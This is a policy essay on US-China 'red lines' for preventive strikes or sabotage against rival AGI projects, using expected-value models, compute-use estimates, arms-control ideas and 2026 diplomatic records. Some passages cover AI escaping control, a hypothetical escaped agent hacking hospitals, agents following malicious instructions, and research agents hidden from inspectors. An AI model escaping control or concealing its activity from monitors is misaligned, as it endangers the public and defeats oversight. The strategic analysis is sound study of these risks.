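The information about strikes comes from press accounts of the rest of the report and of an online event. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack. A Chinese news article, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), relays a South China Morning Post story that Stokes listed diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China had finished building it. At the event, he urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify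 such action.

Stokes wants officials to study strikes as one option among several, but the Chinese headline says that an American think tank is proposing them. The article does say that a think tank's report is not a government decision. Readers in Beijing could easily learn from it that Americans were discussing an attack without finding out what would trigger one.

The two versions also differ over the aim. Stokes's recommendation refers to stopping China from developing AGI, whereas the Chinese article describes the goal as stopping China from developing it first. Once an American company built AGI, a line against China being first would lapse, but a line against China having AGI at all would stay in force, and the United States would be threatening war to deny China something the United States already had.

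Neither version would be easy to apply. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, or both have it. A preventive strike would have to come while China was on the cusp, but he warns that the phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable. Hendrycks and colleagues rejected AGI as a threshold for much the same reason.

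Stokes also gives reasons for not attacking. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The AGI would need to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and this might sometimes be unworkable. He lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political upheaval. Only new military capabilities and loss of control look like plausible grounds for an urgent attack. The others would probably take years to have an effect, which leaves time for gentler responses.

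There is also some doubt that China is trying to reach this threshold. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but concludes that China's AI community does not treat it as a guiding goal the way Silicon Valley does, and may never do so.

### Judging systems by what they can do

In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026), a former State Department adviser who is also at CNAS, argues that officials should measure the risk from Chinese AI in absolute terms and pay less attention to which country is ahead. A Chinese system that could run a cyber campaign by itself would endanger the United States whether or not an American system was better. He thinks policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

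According to one of his figures, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. A ranking can miss this danger to anyone who uses the agents. The danger would be just as serious if DeepSeek fell another year behind.

Not all of his examples would make good red lines. A laboratory could at least test whether a system can run its own cyber campaign. But he also mentions systems that could suppress dissent on a large scale or lock developing countries into Chinese infrastructure. Suppression would mostly happen inside China, where the government regards it as an internal matter, and dependence on Chinese infrastructure builds up gradually through separate contracts.

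Remler's six recommendations are mostly about finding out what Chinese models can do, and he does not propose strikes, despite his report's title. The Department of Commerce would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each model's release, and the Department of Energy would test the models in secret as part of the Genesis Mission. By June 2026 Commerce had published only three assessments, weeks or months after the models had come out and the analysts had finished their work. A capability threshold would matter little if the government took that long to announce that a model had crossed it.

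Chinese companies make the testing easier by releasing their models with open weights. Remler counts at least seven such developers with formidable systems. American officials can run these models on their own computers and try to make them misbehave. Chinese officials cannot do this with the leading American models, because the companies that own them sell access but do not release the weights.

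But once a model is open to this kind of inspection, force is useless. If thousands of people have copies, bombing the developer's data centre will not take the capability away from anyone. An attacker would have to act before release, when it would know much less about what the model could do. Remler's own measures, such as security alerts and joint work with allies, still make sense after release.

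His standard is also less absolute than it appears. He measures ability without reference to any other country's, but he traces the most serious risks to the Chinese Communist Party's power over the companies that build the models. An American model with the same hacking skill would not count in the same way. Beijing would hardly accept a line that treated the two countries differently. Washington would find it awkward to accept one that applied to everybody, because as long as American models are ahead, they will usually be the first to cross any shared capability threshold.

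### Measuring the lead

The most recent estimate of that lead is vague. According to the Chinese article on Stokes's report, which cites Epoch AI, the United States was several months ahead in advanced models in September 2026. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in April 2025 that China was about six months behind, so the gap does not seem to have changed much.

Which country leads, and by how much, depends on what is being compared. In February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5, which by Remler's account came close to matching GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in widely used tests of programming. Both American models were less than three months old, which suggests that China was roughly that far behind in programming. But Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6, and companies in both countries have unreleased models. Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models,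 which can raise their models' scores without giving the developers the ability to make the next advance on their own. The order might be different in robotics, where Stokes thinks China could achieve a surprise breakthrough.

Even a perfect measurement would soon be out of date, because a relative line moves whenever either country does. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and Beijing has resolved to act if the gap reaches twelve. Count each country's position in months of progress at the old pace. Then

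gap after *t* months = 6 + (American pace − Chinese pace) × *t*.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until the gap reaches 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Never |
| 2 | 1 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 months |
| 10 | 1 | 20 days |

In the fourth row, the Americans cross the line without changing anything they do. China has slowed down, perhaps because it ran short of chips, so an American laboratory that was acceptable in January becomes a target by December. The third row has the opposite problem. The Americans have doubled their pace, but China has sped up too, so they are no closer to the line than in the fourth row.

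Analysts usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which can hide the change altogether. In the second row, after six months, the Americans have made 6 + 12 = 18 months of progress and the Chinese 6. The Americans were at 6 six months earlier, so a newspaper would report an unchanged lead of six months even though the gap had doubled. This matters in practice because METR's central estimate for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was a doubling of pace.

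The problem gets worse if both countries draw relative lines. Suppose Beijing will not tolerate being twelve months behind, and Washington will not tolerate China drawing level. The two lines then permit only an American lead of between zero and twelve months, and the present lead is somewhere in the middle. American efforts to widen the lead bring it closer to Beijing's limit, and Chinese efforts to narrow it bring it closer to Washington's. Estimates of the lead are also uncertain by a few months either way, which is a large part of the permitted range.

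An absolute line avoids this problem because a company can check its own model against it without knowing anything about its rivals. But it does not address the fear of domination, since one country could stay below every agreed threshold and still pull steadily ahead in everything else.

### When an attack would pay

Whichever line a government announces, it will attack only if it expects to be better off. A simple model shows what that depends on. Let *q* be the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival's project will bring a decisive advantage. Let *e* be the chance that an attack would stop the project, *L* the loss if the rival did gain that advantage, and *c* the cost of attacking. An attack pays when

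*q* × *e* × *L* > *c*.

Set the loss at 100 and the cost at 20. If the attack has an even chance of success, it pays once

*q* > 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 0.4.

If the attack has only a one in four chance, *q* has to exceed 0.8. The table gives the trigger for other values.

| Chance that an attack works | Trigger if *c* = 10 | Trigger if *c* = 20 | Trigger if *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
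| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Never pays |

Most of an attacker's expected loss comes from the risk of a wider war. A figure of 20 might consist of 5 for the operation and its diplomatic consequences, plus 15 for a 15% chance of a war as bad as the defeat the government fears. If the chance of war were 50%, the total would be 55, and an attack with an even chance of success could never be worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected loss of 50 at most. The risk of war is a large part of the reason for doubting that nuclear powers would bomb each other's data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst quoted in the Chinese article, warned of such a war and called it reckless to strike a data centre over uses it might never have.

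Covert sabotage has a different trigger. Suppose a cyberattack has only a one in ten chance of stopping the project, but its *c* is just 2. The attack is worth doing once *q* exceeds 0.2, which is well below the threshold for a bombing raid. Wilkins quotes Stokes's suggestion that such attacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", which would mean that *c* is small. A government may therefore have several red lines for the same project, one for each action it might take.

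Fear of an accident lowers all of these triggers. If a state believes there is an additional 10% chance that the project will escape control, with equally bad results, the condition becomes (*q* + 0.1) × *e* × *L* > *c*, and the trigger in the basic example falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

It is easy to overestimate how well an attack would work. Suppose a country's leading AI project uses a fifth of its computing power, and an enemy destroys three-fifths of the country's total. The government could give the remaining two-fifths to the project, which would then have twice as many chips as before, though moving the work would take time and other industries would suffer. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If that puts the chance of success below 0.2, an attack that does the attacker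 20 units of harm is not worthwhile, even if the rival would otherwise be certain to gain a decisive advantage.

The model treats the decision as a single choice between attacking and doing nothing, though a government could also wait, negotiate, or, as Stokes suggests, steal the technology. Its numbers are invented, and no cabinet would agree on a figure for national defeat. Still, the model shows that the trigger depends on a belief about the future. Two analysts could look at the same satellite pictures, and the one who put *q* at 0.5 would recommend an attack while the one who put it at 0.3 would not. A change of government in the rival state or one persuasive briefing would be enough to cross the line, even if nothing changed at the data centre.

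### Whose beliefs count

Policymakers in Washington have taken the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously for some time. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would secure lasting dominance. Together these ideas imply a high value of *q*, and they led to the Biden administration's attempt to slow China by restricting chips.

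According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. He adds that US officials and company leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, so neither government appears to see a disastrous moment approaching.

The difference could still cause trouble. A Chinese official who thinks AGI would change little may approve an enormous project without suspecting that anyone abroad sees it as a bid for supremacy. The official needs to know the American estimate of *q*, and a Chinese estimate is a poor substitute. American planners could make the opposite mistake and expect Chinese sabotage that nobody in Beijing is considering.

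The belief in a decisive advantage may also be wrong. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on this. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end nuclear deterrence. No country could test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the target could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering a warhead. Even a country that AGI had made far richer and stronger could not safely invade a nuclear power. On this view, *q* is small and attacking an AI project is rarely worthwhile.

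But Fearon would have to persuade the leaders who decide whether to act. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warns that a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first".

Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups, each of which affects a different part of the inequality. Hardening, hiding or duplicating AI facilities lowers *e*. Threatening retaliation raises *c*, although the threat is weak against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance, such as openness about a project or an offer to share its benefits, makes leaving the project alone more attractive by lowering either the chance of domination or the loss it would cause.

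*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) took this further. Frelinger and Mueller see the danger in the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against whatever an opponent's AI might make possible. A country that expected to survive coming second would put *L* far below 100. If *L* were 30, an attack that cost 20 and had an even chance of success would never be worthwhile.

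Exercises can show what officials believe before a crisis happens. The RAND Corporation has been running a series of them called Day After AGI, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, Two Moonshots. Each scenario presents a national crisis that is also a sign that very powerful AI is on the way, and participants work out what it means under the direction of a simulated national security adviser. The exercise that Stokes recommends would need to go further and make players say at what point they would intervene. It would also be useful to ask each player for a value of *q*. If experienced officials looking at the same evidence gave values from 0.1 to 0.9, a foreign government would be unlikely to guess where the American line lay.

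### Too early and too late

As a project advances, it tends to become more likely to produce a decisive advantage and harder to stop. At first, nobody can be sure that the project will lead anywhere, but it is easy to disrupt. Later, the danger is clear, but the owner has copies of its models in several places and perhaps AI systems to defend them. Mazarr notes that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack. If the loss is 100 and the cost is 20, a project might develop as follows.

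| Stage of the project | *q* | *e* | Expected gain from attacking | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 | No |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.45 | 22.5 | Yes |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | No |

An attack makes sense only in the middle stage of a project. The project's owner therefore has a strong reason to hide that stage or rush through it, and the rival has a reason to attack on thin evidence before the chance passes. A better intelligence service would help the rival recognise the middle stage but would not make it longer.

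Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that speed could be good. She sees most of the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might leave them with less to misjudge. Her proposal would shorten the table's middle stage. Brundage objects that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. That would make losing control more likely and so strengthen the case for an attack. Kreps's proposal also depends on transparency, which competitors are likely to give up first.

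### One leap or a thousand steps

Mazarr rejects the assumption made so far, that a project either brings a decisive advantage or doesn't. He expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps" spread unevenly across different fields. If so, neither country would face an advance that put it behind in everything at once.

He gives several reasons why even very capable AI would take time to translate into power. Biology, scientific discovery in general and strategic decision-making involve so many interacting causes that extra intelligence does not produce proportionally better results. When AI does make a discovery, people still have to validate it and manufacture the goods. He also thinks that superintelligence will probably need new methods beyond current language models, and that a greater variety of methods makes an uneven arrival even more likely.

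If he is right, a government would never find a good moment to attack. Suppose that a rival will eventually inflict a loss of 100 on it, in 20 steps of 5, and that attacking would cause it a loss of 20. Preventing any one step would save it 5 at most. Schelling's child gets into the water in the same gradual way. A path that Mazarr considers stable could therefore still end in a serious defeat for a government that let each step pass. The government could add up the losses from all the steps still to come and attack at the start, but it would again be relying on a guess about where those steps led.

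Unlike in ordinary salami tactics, the other country can keep up, because between steps it can copy the advance, steal it or build a defence. Mazarr's own strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, is designed to use that time. It calls for a mutual pledge not to attack, better intelligence on AI progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, a society that can withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. He expects the main trouble to come from a growing series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist's pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure or a model that causes harm by itself. Few of them would come from a rival power, and bombing its data centres would not prevent them.

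The opposing view is that automated research would turn a small lead into a large one before anyone could react. The last row of the table on relative lines shows that if the leader works at ten times the old pace, a six-month lead grows to twelve months in 20 days and to 114 months, or nine and a half years, by the end of a year. A rival that had planned to copy each advance in turn would still be working on the first.

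Mazarr's point about validation and manufacturing is a good reply to much of this. Nine years of progress in AI research does not produce nine years' worth of new submarines. But the point is weakest for software, because a cyberweapon needs no factory and an AI system can test a better training method on chips its owner already has. AI has also advanced fastest in these fields, so any sudden jump will probably happen there.

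The evidence from 2026 fits the gradual account better but doesn't rule out the other. American and Chinese models remained months apart, and at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a lead would take half a year to grow from six months of progress to twelve. That is slow enough for a rival to notice if it is looking at the right measure. Mazarr concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as the facts, and that a leader who expected a sudden jump might act rashly even if progress were gradual. Such a leader could see any advance as the last point at which an attack would still work.

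## Telling ordinary AI work from a destabilizing project

A leader who wanted to stop a rival's AI project in time would first have to work out which data centres to worry about. Colossus II, in Memphis, Tennessee, illustrates the difficulty. SpaceX owns it, trains its Grok models there and rents out some of the chips. In May 2026, according to a securities filing that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus II and the original Colossus. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and the chips would then go back to SpaceX without any change visible in satellite photographs of the site.

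### How a data centre divides its work

AI companies do not publish a breakdown for single sites, but there are some company-wide figures that separate inference from research and development (R&D). Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, and R&D covers experiments, training and everything else that goes into the next model.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing that year about evenly between R&D and inference. Another Epoch AI estimate puts inference at about 40%. Inference's share had grown since 2024, when it was about 31%. According to figures Epoch AI collected, OpenAI reportedly spent $1.8 billion on inference that year, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research.

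Anthropic seems to have moved the other way, toward R&D. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that in 2025 the company spent about $2.7 billion on compute for inference and $4.1 billion on compute for R&D, so roughly 40% went to serving customers. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Different accounting may explain some of this change. The shares could also change again soon, because spending is growing so fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone.

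Training the models that AI companies release takes up a small share of their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share spent on final training runs at 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Zhipu (Z.ai) and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese company. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released.

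Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips follows these proportions, with 30% of its capacity for customers.

| Use | Chips |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 30,000 |
| Final training runs | 7,000 to 16,000 |
| Experiments, artificial data and other research | 54,000 to 63,000 |
| AI research agents | Unknown, included in the rows above |

This is only a rough guide, because the percentages refer to money rather than chips and a real site may specialise in one kind of work.

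The last row matters most for a red line at automated research, and no company has published a figure for it. A research agent is a model answering requests, so a chip does much the same work whether the agent is improving a training method or fixing a customer's payroll program. The agents may not need many chips either. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run at least 33 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. A company with 5% of that memory could run 1.65 million, so a fleet of 10,000 AI researchers would occupy about 0.6% of its capacity. Their experiments would need far more capacity, but might look just like those that human researchers already run.

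A company can move chips from one use to another mostly by loading different software. Final training runs are the easiest use to recognise, because they keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, whereas experiments stop and start. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because the model makes many attempts at each task and learns from the results, so much of the computing resembles ordinary inference.

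Even spare capacity can add up. If a third of the 30,000 customer chips are free for eight hours each night, and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they can perform

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 28,800 ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

a night. In nine nights they would pass the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and the customers would notice nothing.

### The "dead zone" for arms control

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how well rivals can limit a technology depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces (integration).

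How closely inspectors have to look depends on how hard it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and what else they learn depends on how widely the technology is used. A warship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, so a rival can count warships without going aboard. Centrifuges are harder to judge because the same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. But nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of a country's military or economy. If a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, inspectors have to look closely at things that governments and companies want to hide. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, and they put AI in it.

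Military and civilian uses of AI are hard to distinguish, as the 100,000-chip example suggests. A red line around destabilizing projects requires an even finer distinction, because an intelligence recursion could begin at a company that has never sold anything to a military.

AI is also highly integrated into civilian life and government work. OpenAI has around a billion users, and by November 2024 Anthropic had put a Claude model on a Top Secret network to help the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons assess risks. Foreign inspectors could therefore come across private conversations, trade secrets and classified work.

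But the most advanced AI work is less widespread than AI in general. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. All five are American, so Chinese inspectors could start with them without inspecting most of the world's AI chips, though they would have to watch for companies that rented more computing.

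Vaynman and Volpe also overstate their case when they say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories, citing DeepSeek's success despite American chip controls. Although chips have many uses, TSMC's dominance makes advanced chipmaking a narrow niche.

### An AI cartel

Governments can make technologies easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe write that in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets still stood above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart. The two governments used the silos so that their missiles could survive an attack.

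Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to do something similar on purpose. Their "AI cartel" would agree on standards that distinguish military from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips, stay off civilian networks and record their reasoning in a form that people can check. Members would audit one another and sell military AI only to countries that followed the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports.

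Companies would join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could insist on certified products, as some retailers do with timber. Firms outside the cartel might lose access to markets. America's chemical industry, for example, stood to lose up to $600 million a year if left out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can also take on some of the cost of compliance, as they do when customs officers enforce the rules against trade in conflict diamonds.

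The proposal has a serious gap when applied to red lines, because it marks weapons and not research. A watermark in a missile's guidance software doesn't show what experiments an AI company is running. A missing watermark also proves little, since anyone cheating would leave it out.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a cartel is possible only if being first to AGI would not bring "massive preemptive advantages", an assumption that many supporters of red lines reject. If it would, the temptation to cheat would be too strong. The cartel is therefore most likely to work when states have less reason to threaten one another's AI projects.

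But the cartel could apply the idea behind the missile silos to research by agreeing to run heavily automated AI research only at a few declared sites, on separate networks and with a fixed number of chips. Running research agents anywhere else would then break the rules, whatever the agents were working on. Companies would dislike losing the freedom to move work around, and inspectors would still need some way to check ordinary data centres for hidden agents.

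### Why a better coding tool is a better AI researcher

Abecassis objects that a model which is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. This objection would apply even if states knew what every data centre was used for. He sees it as a problem for *Superintelligence Strategy*, which seems to promise that states can enjoy safe AI progress without provoking an attack.

Business plans can make commercial work and AI research even harder to separate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's securities filing to mean that its core plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, Anthropic sees automated AI research as part of competing for customers, so a foreign government could not treat a commercial motive as reassuring.

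The objection is strong against a red line based on what a model can do, but weaker against one based on how a company uses it. A bank with an excellent coding model cannot start an intelligence recursion, because it lacks the chips to run the experiments and doesn't have the private code and data behind the model. Only a few companies have all of these. Being good at programming also doesn't make a model equally good at research, as tests by Kirgis and colleagues showed. That gap may close, so a state relying on it would have to keep checking that it still exists.

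### Inspections that reveal only a verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections will let states distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, and so avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Unlike a missile deployment, however, the computation running on a chip cannot be observed from the air.

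They therefore suggest, more speculatively, that an AI system do the inspecting. It would examine the code and commands at a site and issue a short report, or just a verdict on whether the site was complying. Ideally, the foreign government would learn only whether the site was creating new destabilizing models. This would be harder with a human inspector, who would remember what they saw and might pass it on.

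If this worked, it would address the main difficulty in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, because inspectors could look closely without carrying secrets away. But both governments would have to trust the inspecting system. The host would worry that it was secretly sending data to the visitor's government, and the visitor would worry that the host was feeding it false records. The system would also have to run continuously, because a company could change what its chips were doing the day after an inspection.

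Someone would also have to specify what the system should look for. If it checked only whether a site was creating new models, it could clear a site where research agents design better training methods for use elsewhere.

Rare violations make even a very accurate system hard to act on. Suppose one site in 1,000 is doing forbidden work, and the system gives the right verdict 99% of the time. It will probably catch the guilty site, but will also flag about ten innocent ones. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is then

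0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9.99) ≈ 9%.

A bad verdict would be a good reason for a second inspection, and a terrible reason for an airstrike.

### The circularity of winning inspections by threat

Abecassis argues that relying on inspections is circular, because a state needs to threaten sabotage to get them but needs their findings to know when to carry out the threat. Even if threats against other targets persuaded a rival to allow inspections, he warns, states would have to be extremely suspicious of what they saw. That is reasonable, because a government that admits inspectors under duress has a strong incentive to steer them away from the sites that matter.

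A state can learn something about a rival's AI projects without inspections, so the problem is not completely circular. Hendrycks and colleagues treat spying as a source of information alongside inspection, so a state can start with what its spies find and ask to inspect the sites that look most worrying. If the rival refuses, the state can respond to the refusal, which it can observe without knowing what is inside the site.

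A rival state learns more from a refusal when innocent sites rarely refuse. Suppose its spies put the chance that a site is destabilizing at 10%, and that 95% of destabilizing sites would refuse an inspection. If half of innocent sites would also refuse, to protect their trade secrets, a refusal raises the estimate only to about 17%. If inspections reveal so little that just 5% of innocent sites would refuse, a refusal raises it to about 68%. In the earlier example, where an attack was worthwhile only above 40%, the threat would be credible in the second case but not in the first. Verdict-only inspections would therefore help break the circle as well as protect secrets, provided that both sides trusted the technology before the crisis began.

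Bargaining may be a better way to start than threats. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states wanting the benefits of more capable AI will have an incentive to accept inspections, because inspections reduce the risk of sabotage. Mueller thinks that offers of openness or joint AI development work best when the benefits continue as long as the other side behaves well. A first exchange could cover as little as one declared data centre in each country.

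Iran's case supports this approach. Decades before Netanyahu drew his red line, Iran had accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe argue that these existing commitments made its later activities much harder to hide. But Mueller points out that openness can also make an attack easier. For example, inspectors might learn which hall holds the research agents, and a rival could use that information to target it.

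### Three tests for tolerated work

Inspectors would still need a rule for which AI work to tolerate. They could sort work by its purpose, the type of computing it uses or the model it produces, but each rule would get some cases wrong.

| Test | Would wrongly forbid | Would wrongly allow |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A small laboratory that announces a superintelligence project it has no means of completing | A company that fully automates AI research in order to sell better coding tools |
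| Type of computing | A large training run for a weather model | Research agents running on the same servers as a chatbot |
| Resulting model | A coding model that customers use for payroll software | A team of weaker models that can do AI research together |

Sorting projects by purpose comes closest to what states fear, but it relies on what people say about their own aims. It would also punish honesty, because if a government treated Anthropic's filing as evidence of a destabilizing project, other companies would learn to leave such plans out of theirs.

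The type of computing is easier to check from on-site records. In the 100,000-chip example, a ban on all R&D would shut down about 70% of the site, most of it ordinary experiments. A ban on final training runs alone would affect at most 16%, and would leave the company free to look for better algorithms. MIRI's draft treaty allows some harmless cases by special permission, which works only if the rivals have already agreed who grants it.

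Testing the resulting model doesn't require guessing about motives or depend on how the developer made it. Its main weakness is timing, because the model must exist before anyone can test it and later improvements can make the results outdated.

Inspectors could better identify a dangerous project by tracking how the results of AI work are used. A fix to a customer's payroll program benefits the customer, while a better training method found by a research agent may go into the next model, which then does the next round of research. Company records could show which experiments the agents ran and whether the next model used what they found. This would distinguish a bank from an AI laboratory even if both used the same software. It would not distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary AI-assisted research, though, because AI already helps with nearly all of Anthropic's R&D work. Inspectors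 would also have to judge how much of the work people still directed.

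## What Washington and Beijing have declared

Inspectors can check only for what two governments have agreed to ban. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about accidents. Neither appears to have said publicly which AI developments by the other would lead it to act.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing went more than two years without official talks on AI, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China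 agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The texts otherwise match almost word for word, but the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the State Council "in" November.

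The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The Chinese text doesn't use the term. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. If Washington now uses the word for every chatbot, an American warning about a Chinese "super intelligence project" could refer to a phone app or to an attempt at world domination.

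Neither government defined what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) finds it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. That would presumably cover an AI agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory and hacked American hospitals. It might not cover a huge training run that was going to plan, although a rival would probably want to know about that even more. MIRI's suggestion that the two countries warn each other of major training runs would need a broader definition of an incident.

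A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may help.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met again on time. Trump and Xi talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. Neither government seems to have announced one by early December. The leaders were due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

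### Humans and military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from him: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A drone that chose its own target would break the first version but probably not the other two.

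This is one official's paraphrase. In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but the account contains no agreement about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. By comparison, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written summary of the meeting.

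Even a signed version would cover how armies use AI, not who develops it. A country could keep a human in charge of every missile while its laboratories handed all their research to machines.

### The Qiushi essay and the American position

The most striking Chinese statement came in November from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, rather than from the government. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

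Threatening to stop a dangerous project makes sense only for a government that believes in the danger, so the essay is some evidence that Beijing could one day make such a threat. It also seems inconsistent with the Chinese scepticism that a professor described to Field and colleagues in 2025. But a party journal can publish an idea without the leadership adopting it, and the reported parts of the essay don't connect the danger to a particular American project or to any Chinese response. Beijing's diplomatic language was more conventional, with a foreign ministry spokeswoman quoted by China News Service objecting to ideological lines and exclusive blocs in AI three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

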